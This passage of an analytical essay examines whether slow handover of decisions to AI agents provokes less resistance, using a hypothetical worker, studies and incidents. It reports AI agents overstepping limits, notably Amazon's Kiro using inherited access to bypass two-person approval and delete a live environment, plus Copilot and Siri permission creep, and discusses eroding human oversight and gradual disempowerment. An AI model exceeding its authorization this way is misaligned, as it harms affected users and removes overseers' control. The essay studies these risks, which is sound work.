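To isolate the effect of speed, we can compare two changes that differ only in speed. Suppose head office wants the agent to take over ten of Ruth's decisions, such as which meetings to accept, which emails to answer first and which orders to approve. In the fast version, the agent takes over all ten on 1 January. In the slow version, it takes over one on the first of each month and has all ten by 1 October. In both versions, Ruth loses the same decisions and nobody asks her.

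### Why slow change might be quieter

Losing control of the newsletters is hardly worth an email to the manager. If every step is that small, Ruth could lose all ten decisions without ever being annoyed enough to complain, whereas losing them all on the same morning would obviously be a big change.

This argument assumes that she compares each loss with the ten decisions she started with, but she might instead compare it with the decisions she has left. January's step would then take a tenth of her decisions, June's a fifth, September's half and October's all of them. Her resistance should therefore grow over the year if people react to the share of their freedoms they lose, though the evidence that they do is mixed.

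A slow handover also gives staff no single event to object to, whereas a fast one gives everyone in Ruth's grade the same grievance on the same day. When the change is slow, a worker who is annoyed about meetings in March may find that her colleagues got over their own grievances in February, and it is harder to say exactly what the company should reverse.

The most important reason is probably that people come to expect less control. By August, Ruth may think of approvals as the agent's job, so when it starts approving larger orders, she doesn't lose anything she still considered hers. She would be comparing August with July, and little changed between the two months.

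### Why it might not be

Small irritations could also add up. In the thesis on repeated threats, Archer suggested that several threats in close succession may arouse more reactance than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because the first makes people notice the next. *The reactive spiral* (2024) reports preliminary support for the idea that reactance left over from one threat strengthens the reaction to another. Sharon and Jack Brehm suggested in 1981 that this happens only when the two threats are related, but the new data did not support that limit. If unrelated threats can have this effect, an irritating new expenses policy in April could make Ruth react more strongly to the agent's next step in May.

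Whether monthly steps add up depends on how quickly the irritation fades. Suppose each lost decision arouses one unit of reactance, and a share *r* of whatever Ruth feels carries over to the next month. After *n* monthly steps, she feels

1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

units, or simply *n* if nothing fades. In the fast version, she feels ten units on 1 January, and these then fade at the same rate.

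| Share carried over each month | Slow version, 1 October | Fast version, 1 January | Fast version, 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 10 | 0 |
| Half | 2.0 | 10 | Less than 0.1 |
| 90% | 6.5 | 10 | 3.9 |
| All | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The units are invented, but the pattern would hold for any steady rate of fading. The slow handover never makes Ruth angrier than the fast one did at its peak, but it leaves her angrier in October, unless her anger never fades. The slow handover would need the kind of amplification that Archer suggested to produce a higher peak. The study of fruit and vegetables in the 2015 special issue found effects up to four months later, which suggests that quite a lot can carry over, though its topic was far from losing decisions at work.

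People can also notice a gradual handover all at once. The $400 order that went through without Ruth could make her look back and count everything the agent now does. In the fast version, she would have known the total from the beginning.

Finally, ten months gives staff time to organize. They can compare notes, collect examples of the agent's mistakes and take them to a union before they lose most of the decisions. Objecting may also seem more worthwhile because the later steps haven't happened yet. By Laurin and colleagues' account, an unfinished restriction should provoke resistance because it is not yet absolute.

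### What the experiments cover

No experiment seems to have varied how quickly a restriction was introduced while keeping its final size the same. The experiment with the closest design was about dishonesty, and its results are no longer credible.

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, asked whether people accept others' bad conduct more readily when it worsens slowly. In the first study, 76 participants saw pictures of jars holding about $10 in pennies and approved or rejected someone else's estimate of the amount. They earned 4% of each estimate they approved, but risked a $5 penalty if the estimate was more than 10% off. For half the participants, the estimates stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 at the same point. From then on, both groups judged identical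 estimates.

Gino and Bazerman reported that the gradual group approved 52% of the inflated estimates, compared with 24% for the abrupt group. In a second study of 74 participants, the figures were 43% and 12%.

Bazerman no longer stands by the paper. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators describe who handled the data in their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper and that it did not confirm the original results. He added that Gino helped collect the data for all four studies and that he never had access to the raw data. According to *The Fraudulent Science of Success*, an article in The Atlantic, an internal Harvard report concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers. She denies misconduct. Even so, the failed replication and missing raw data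 are reason enough to set the 2009 paper's numbers aside.

Even accurate numbers would have had little bearing on Ruth's case, because the participants were judging someone else's honesty, were paid to approve and had lost no freedom of their own. The design is still useful because both groups reached the same end point by different routes.

*The Slippery-Slope Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes another experiment, in which participants cheated at twice the rate of the other groups when their opportunities to cheat started small and gradually increased. The experiment concerns people's own conduct, so it is more relevant to the version in which Ruth extends the agent's powers herself. People may take a large step more easily after several small ones. But cheating brought a reward and perhaps some guilt, and delegating purchase orders may bring neither.

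Evidence from real policies doesn't settle whether slow change prevents pushback either. Mazis studied a detergent ban that took effect on a single day, and he compared customers by how much they had to change, not how fast. Comparing phased policies with sudden ones would not be a fair test, because governments may phase in the changes they expect people to resist most. Phased policies could then look more unpopular even if phasing had helped.

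### Users who stop approving each step

The best data on a handover of control as it happens come from computer programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. By default, the agent asks the user to approve each action. Users can turn off these requests, and they can interrupt the agent at any time.

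| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupted | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the first row as trust that builds steadily, and both rows together as a change in how people supervise. Newer users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

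Trust may well be part of it. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. They seem to have had good reason to intervene less, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

The reasons for interrupting also suggest that many users are paying attention. In 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If people had drifted into ignoring the agent, they would probably interrupt less over time.

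But interrupting is a looser check than approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90% of turns. A user who stops approving actions and interrupts slightly more often could still catch fewer mistakes than before. The two averages also don't show that the same people approve everything automatically and interrupt more often. Assuming sessions of equal length, the average would also be 9% if the 40% who approve everything automatically never interrupted and the other 60% interrupted in 15% of turns.

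Drift has happened elsewhere. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 reported failures of AI systems, including a fatal crash involving a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months. He was supposed to supervise the system but had largely stopped. On his last trip it was engaged for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

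Anthropic acknowledges more mundane explanations for its figures. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Some may always have disliked approving every action and been happy to delegate, but taken a while to change the setting.

The smooth rise in automatic approval doesn't show that individuals changed gradually either. If one person switches it on after 40 sessions, another after 200 and another after 600, the average rises gradually even though each person changed all at once. The most experienced users are also unusual. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent would not have used it that much.

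These users all chose the change, and no comparison group changed faster or was forced to change, so the data can't show whether the slow pace prevented pushback. The data do show that users kept handing over more control without obvious distress. Ruth might supervise her agent less well than programmers do, because they can test code within minutes, while she may not discover a bad order until it arrives.

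### Permissions that outgrow their purpose

In the version where Ruth hands over her work by choice, she agrees to every step, but permissions can also spread without any new agreement. Wang and colleagues call this overextension of delegated authority and found it in 44 of their 695 incidents, or about 6%. In 28 of the 44, the system was working largely on its own.

In December 2025, for example, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was given a bug to fix. This let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, though nobody had decided that it could stand in for the second person. It began deleting and rebuilding the environment, which took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

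Sometimes a permission stays the same while the circumstances around it change. Microsoft's Copilot assistant kept returning material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. Users had allowed Apple's assistant Siri to listen for the words "Hey Siri", but a lawsuit alleged that it also recorded other conversations and passed data to advertisers. Apple paid $95 million to settle without admitting liability.

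These cases fall between a chosen handover and an imposed one, because people started the delegation but never agreed to its full extent. If Ruth allowed the agent to reorder printer paper and later found it renewing software contracts, reactance theory would predict that she would respond more like someone who was never asked. She may also find out only after the agent has made many such decisions.

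The Siri lawsuit shows that some people push back after such a discovery, but not how many users minded. Wang and colleagues drew on two public databases of reported incidents, so they would have missed any permission that spread unnoticed. They warn that their counts don't show how common each failure is. Kiro gained its extra authority in one step, whereas the permissions in Ruth's case would grow over months.

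### Ten decisions at two speeds

The four accounts make different predictions when head office imposes the ten changes on Ruth.

| | All ten on 1 January | One a month until October |
|---|---|---|
| Reactance | Strong resistance at once | Little at first, then more if irritation accumulates or one step reveals the total |
| Learned helplessness | One failed round of objections, so probably little lasting passivity | Up to ten failed objections, so more passivity by autumn, unless it wears off between steps |
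| Rationalization | Approval once the change looks final | Approval of the steps already taken, resistance to those still open |
| No loss is felt | Little reaction if the agent works well | The same, with more time to see whether it works |

Laurin and colleagues doubt that people would rationalize a very sudden restriction, so the rationalization account may not apply there. The helplessness prediction assumes that Ruth objects every month, because she can't learn that objecting fails unless she tries it.

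Speed matters differently when Ruth chooses the handover. Signing up for everything at once is one decision, but extending the agent's powers monthly is ten, and she can stop at any point. She may hand over less in the slow version because she has more chances to say no, or more if each request seems too small to refuse. An experiment has to measure both how much people give away and how they feel about it.

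### An experiment on speed and consent

A researcher could recruit office workers at several companies and randomly assign them to hand over the same ten decisions to the agent either quickly or slowly. Half of each group would be asked before every change and could refuse it. The other half would have no say. Each of them would be paired with someone who was asked, as in the yoked experiments on dogs, and the agent would take over the same decisions on the same dates for both. Any difference between partners would then come from having been asked.

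Half of the fast groups should lose all ten decisions in January and half in October. If all of them began in January, they would have lived with the full handover for nine months by the time the slow groups completed theirs. Their anger could have faded by then, as in the table of invented units, and a researcher who measured everyone in October might wrongly conclude that a fast handover calms people. Another group would keep all its decisions, to show how opinions change over the year without a handover.

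The order in which people hand over decisions also matters. Wheeler and colleagues open their survey with an imaginary woman named Maya, who approves a rebooked flight and a dinner recipe with a tap but hesitates when the same agent offers to adjust her blood-pressure medication. Real handovers often begin with small decisions like the recipe. The researcher should randomize the order of the ten decisions. Otherwise, the slow groups would keep the decisions they care about until the end, and the experiment could not separate the effect of starting slowly from the effect of starting with trivial decisions.

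Before the first change, participants would state how much money they would accept to give up each decision, and how far they thought they could reverse a change they disliked. During the year, the researcher would record their anger after each step, their complaints and their attempts to overrule the agent. The agent would also make a few deliberate mistakes to show who was still supervising it. In the last month, everyone would receive a list of all the decisions the agent had taken over and a working switch to take them back. An unrelated task would then test whether people who had stopped trying to control the agent also gave up more easily elsewhere.

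| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The slow groups resist less throughout, whether or not anyone asked them | Slowness lowers reactance in its own right |
| Asking makes a large difference and speed makes none | Everyday slow handovers are quiet because people choose them |
| The slow groups resist less until they see the list, then as much as the rest | Slowness postpones the reaction |
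| The slow groups resist more by October | Irritation accumulates |
| The slow groups rarely complain but use the switch as often as the fast groups | They were resigned |
| The slow groups rarely complain, leave the switch alone and want less money for the decisions than they did in January | They rationalized the loss or stopped seeing the decisions as theirs |

The last result would fit two explanations. Announcing that the whole arrangement was under review would help to separate them, because this should weaken approval only if that approval came from rationalization.

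The experiment would have to be large. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, like the one Harari and Amir found with AI, requires about 175 people in each of two groups. Detecting that the effect of speed is larger by that amount when nobody asks than when somebody does requires about 350 people in each of four groups.

Some participants would also leave before October, and those who hated the agent would probably leave first. The researcher should count these departures as an outcome, because a company that looked only at the remaining staff would conclude that everyone had adjusted.

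## Can control be won back once people object?

Suppose Ruth finally objects after two years. Another large order has gone through against her wishes, and she wants the approvals back. Her anger gives her a reason to act, but whether acting changes anything depends on what has happened to her office, skills and influence in the meantime.

### What it takes to undo a handover

Ruth needs to know what she has lost, but the agent's log doesn't show which of the orders it approved she would have rejected, so she may struggle to prove that the team now buys worse things. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, describe a similar problem for whole societies. AI developers can keep text from before chatbots existed, but they can't keep a population whose decisions chatbots have never influenced, so after enough years there may be nobody left to compare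 with.

She also needs the old system to still be in place. If the company has cancelled the old purchasing software and moved the clerk who matched invoices, getting the "approve" button back achieves little. Economists call a choice locked in when money already spent, established routines and the need to coordinate make it hard to reverse, even if it was never the best one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the example of railway gauges, which Parliament settled for Great Britain in 1846.

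Ruth must also still be able to do the job, and someone with power over the agent must have a reason to listen to her.

Delay can make control harder to win back. Suppose the agent's bad orders cost the team $200 a month and the company looks two years ahead, so taking approvals back would save $4,800. After three months, switching back might cost $1,000, because the old software still runs and Ruth remembers the suppliers. After two years, it might cost $8,000. The company would then have good reason to act on her complaint at three months but not at two years, even though the agent is just as bad at both times.

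### The exam grades of August 2020

The British government cancelled school exams in the summer of 2020 because of the pandemic. Schools instead sent Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, a grade for each student and a ranking of the students in each subject. An automated system then decided the results, which the government abandoned in August, four days after announcing them.

Ofqual expected teachers to be generous, so it ran their grades through a statistical model. For most classes, the model calculated how many of each grade a school should get, mainly from the school's recent results and its students' earlier exam marks, then assigned the grades in the order teachers had ranked the students. A very able student at a school that rarely got top grades could therefore miss out on one however good her work was. For very small classes, Ofqual kept the teachers' grades, which tended to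 help private schools.

A-level results, which decide most university places, came out on Thursday 13 August. About 39% of the grades in England were lower than those teachers had submitted. Students protested outside the Department for Education. On Saturday, Ofqual published rules for appeals and withdrew them within hours, and the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told a newspaper there would be no U-turn. On Monday 17 August, he and Ofqual announced that students would receive the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's.

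Williamson had made the grades sound final. If Laurin and colleagues are right, that should have led some students to start seeing the model's merits. But the protests continued, perhaps because Scotland had shown that a government could back down when it scrapped its own adjusted grades on 11 August.

The students had several advantages that Ruth lacks.

| | Exam grades, August 2020 | Ruth's approvals after two years |
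|---|---|---|
| Knowing what was lost | Students could set the grade against their teachers' predictions | No record of what she would have decided |
| A working alternative | Ofqual already held the teachers' grades | Old software and routines gone |
| Retained skill | Teachers had graded the students weeks before | Two years without practice |
| Leverage | One regulator and one minister, under pressure from voters and the press | A manager, head office and a software supplier who can each refer her to the others |

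The timing also helped the students, because hundreds of thousands of them opened their results on the same morning and so shared a grievance. Ruth and her colleagues don't have this, because their handover is slow and scattered. OpenAI's reversal over GPT-4o was similar to the exam case. The change came on a single date, one company was to blame, and it could switch the old model back on.

The reversal caused problems even under these conditions. The share of A-level grades at A or A* rose to about 38%, from about 25% in 2019, and some universities had more successful applicants than places. It is also a single case that people remember partly because the protesters won, so it can't show how often such protests succeed.

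### Losing the skill

The exam model replaced work that teachers had only just done. When people have handed over a decision for longer, they may be worse at making it after they take it back than they were before.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight suspicious spots in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

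If AI caused the fall, partial reliance on it was enough, because the doctors were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies unaided. But this was an observational study, and other things changed. Critics such as Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The colonoscopies done with AI found adenomas in about 25% of patients, which is also below the rate before AI arrived, although trials have generally found that such tools raise detection. Busier doctors or healthier patients would explain both low rates. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything.

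I would treat the study as a reason to worry and to run a better study. Its findings fit the randomised trials by Liu and colleagues, but neither the study nor the trials show how quickly a lost skill returns with practice, which is what Ruth would need to know.

People could also win control back and then lose it again because their skills have faded. If Ruth wins the approvals back and makes more mistakes than the agent in her first month, her manager has a good argument for returning them to the agent. She might need several months to catch up, and she may not get that long.

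Companies sometimes avoid the problem, at least formally, by keeping a person in charge of the final step. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that in busy settings this person can become a rubber stamp, because the machine supplies both the options and the recommendation. They ask whether the person has the time, information, incentives and engagement to contest what the system proposes. An employee who clicks "approve" 200 times a day may have none of these, even though she still has formal authority.

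### When institutions no longer need people

The exam students had leverage because ministers want votes. Ruth has some leverage because her company needs her work and she could resign or strike with her colleagues. Her leverage shrinks if the agent can do most of her job.

In the conference paper *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this thought to society as a whole, with an argument that first appeared in January 2025 as *Gradual Disempowerment*. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve human interests reasonably well largely because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, make decisions and pass on ideas. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose a reason to look after people and can keep growing without doing so. Votes and consumer spending still push institutions to serve people, but with less force. The three systems also influence each other.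 A company that no longer needs workers can lobby the state, and a state that no longer depends on taxes from wages can ignore those workers.

This can happen without a fight, even if the AI systems do exactly what their operators ask. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a process that starts when a firm makes money from an AI that trades better than people, and its rivals copy it. Later, a board that overrules its AI advisers sees the share price fall, and officials who want to change a public service discover that they don't understand the system that runs it. These people object late, and they fail for the reasons Ruth might. They have no workable alternative and no longer understand enough to build one.

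Those most exposed may also have the least power to intervene. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks over several rounds, in which they could see each other's reasons and revise their answers. In the experts' opinion, AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable, while most responsibility lay with AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. The exam students weren't in charge either, but they could reach the minister who was, whereas a chatbot's user often has no equivalent person to reach. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno contrast human advisers, whom people can question and hold to account, with language models, which may offer opaque reasoning and no recourse.

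### Would people notice and respond?

Jedlička mainly objects that gradual scenarios imagine a public that passively loses control. He notes that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out organised resistance that might slow the process. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička expects reactance to feed such movements, and he thinks today's displaced workers may be better at organising because many are highly skilled. A long quiet period doesn't rule out resistance, since revolts often surprise even the people who take part in them.

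His history shows that people resist, but it is weaker evidence that they regain control. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he doesn't think current protests are large enough to stop the spread of AI. His cases also involve people who could see what was taking their livelihood, so they are more like the exam students than like Ruth, who gave her work away in pieces.

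A different objection is that slowness helps people respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that a sudden AI takeover or coup might be obvious only when it is too late, while a gradual loss gives people years to understand what is happening and to respond with the help of powerful AI. People also have a stronger incentive to act when they stand to lose more.

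*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, by one of the paper's authors, answers this kind of objection. When he explains how people might lose economic power, listeners tell him that the state will redistribute wealth. When he explains why the state might stop caring, they point to culture and democracy, and when he turns to culture, they point back to the economy or the state. Each reply is sensible by itself, but all three safeguards weaken at once as people are needed less. He also doesn't expect future AI to rescue ordinary people, because companies and governments will build the most capable systems, and by then weaker AI will already have changed those institutions' goals.

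That reply is strong against anyone who relies on a single safeguard, but it doesn't show that all the safeguards will fail. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives some reasons to think they won't all fail. People own nearly all capital, so even if wages disappeared, income would flow to owners, whom governments could tax. Only a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, and they could agree to slow down once truthful AI advisers warned them.

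The notes also make a serious attempt to argue the opposite. The people with power might number in the hundreds and distrust each other. They might adopt ideologies under which nothing of value is being lost, and buy AI that flatters them because warnings feel like attacks. Such rationalization would remove their motive to object before anyone tested whether objecting works. The notes conclude that this story is coherent but unlikely. They estimate that scenarios in which all of humanity loses power, even though AI reliably follows its operators' wishes, are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that doesn't follow those wishes. The notes make clear that this is one person's guess after a couple of days' reading.

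Even if the guess is right, it offers Ruth little comfort. If a few hundred people owned and directed the AI, most people would still have lost their leverage.

In the comments under the notes, Kulveit points out that officials have collected customs in the English monarch's name since about the thirteenth century, and that the monarch once had a large say over that money but now has almost none. He takes this as a model of how people could own things on paper without controlling them. A reader objects that kings did not become ceremonial without resisting. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. Both points seem right to me. The kings noticed and resisted, but they failed because the people they depended on had other options.

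The last objection is that losing control might not be bad. According to the notes, people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might serve their interests better than they do. This is the view that no loss is felt, applied to a whole civilisation. It could be true, but people would then be relying on a judgement about the AI that they might later want to revise, so being able to reverse the decision would matter more.

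### Wanting more control

In a Pew Research Center survey in August 2024, 55% of American adults wanted more control over how AI was used in their lives, and 59% felt they had little or none. In a parallel survey of AI experts, 57% wanted more control and 46% felt they had little or none. When Pew asked the public again in June 2025, the share that wanted more control had risen to 61%.

In 2024, 55% of the public gave one answer and 59% gave the other, so between 14% and 55% must have given both. People who gave both are the most likely to be resigned, much like the chatbot users who felt powerless over AI's effect on society.

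The poll answers don't measure how much effort people would make to get more control, since telling a pollster you want it takes only a few seconds. "AI in your life" also covers both a chatbot someone opened and a system that screened her loan application without her knowledge, and she might be delighted with the first and furious about the second.

### After the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents reportedly acted outside their authorization in several incidents. When an agent exceeds its limits, people can see that they have lost control, as Ruth did with the $400 order, so reactance theory would predict some pushback.

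No survey seems to have asked the same people the same question before and after these incidents, and Pew's figures predate them. A later rise in the share who want more control wouldn't show that the incidents caused it. That share grew by six points between 2024 and 2025, so another six-point rise could be a continuation of the trend.

Changes in use would be just as ambiguous, since some people, like Rhonda, keep using a chatbot after it has failed them badly. Total use could also keep growing as the most alarmed people left, if enough new users joined.

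Policy changes can be hard to trace to an incident, because a company that pauses a system afterwards may be responding to its own engineers, to a regulator or to a plan it had already made. In 2020 the link was clear because the government withdrew the grades that students were protesting about. For the incidents of 2026, comparable evidence would be a rule whose makers name the incident as their reason. Even such a rule might not restore any control, since making companies test agents more carefully could prevent accidents without giving Ruth a way to stop an order.
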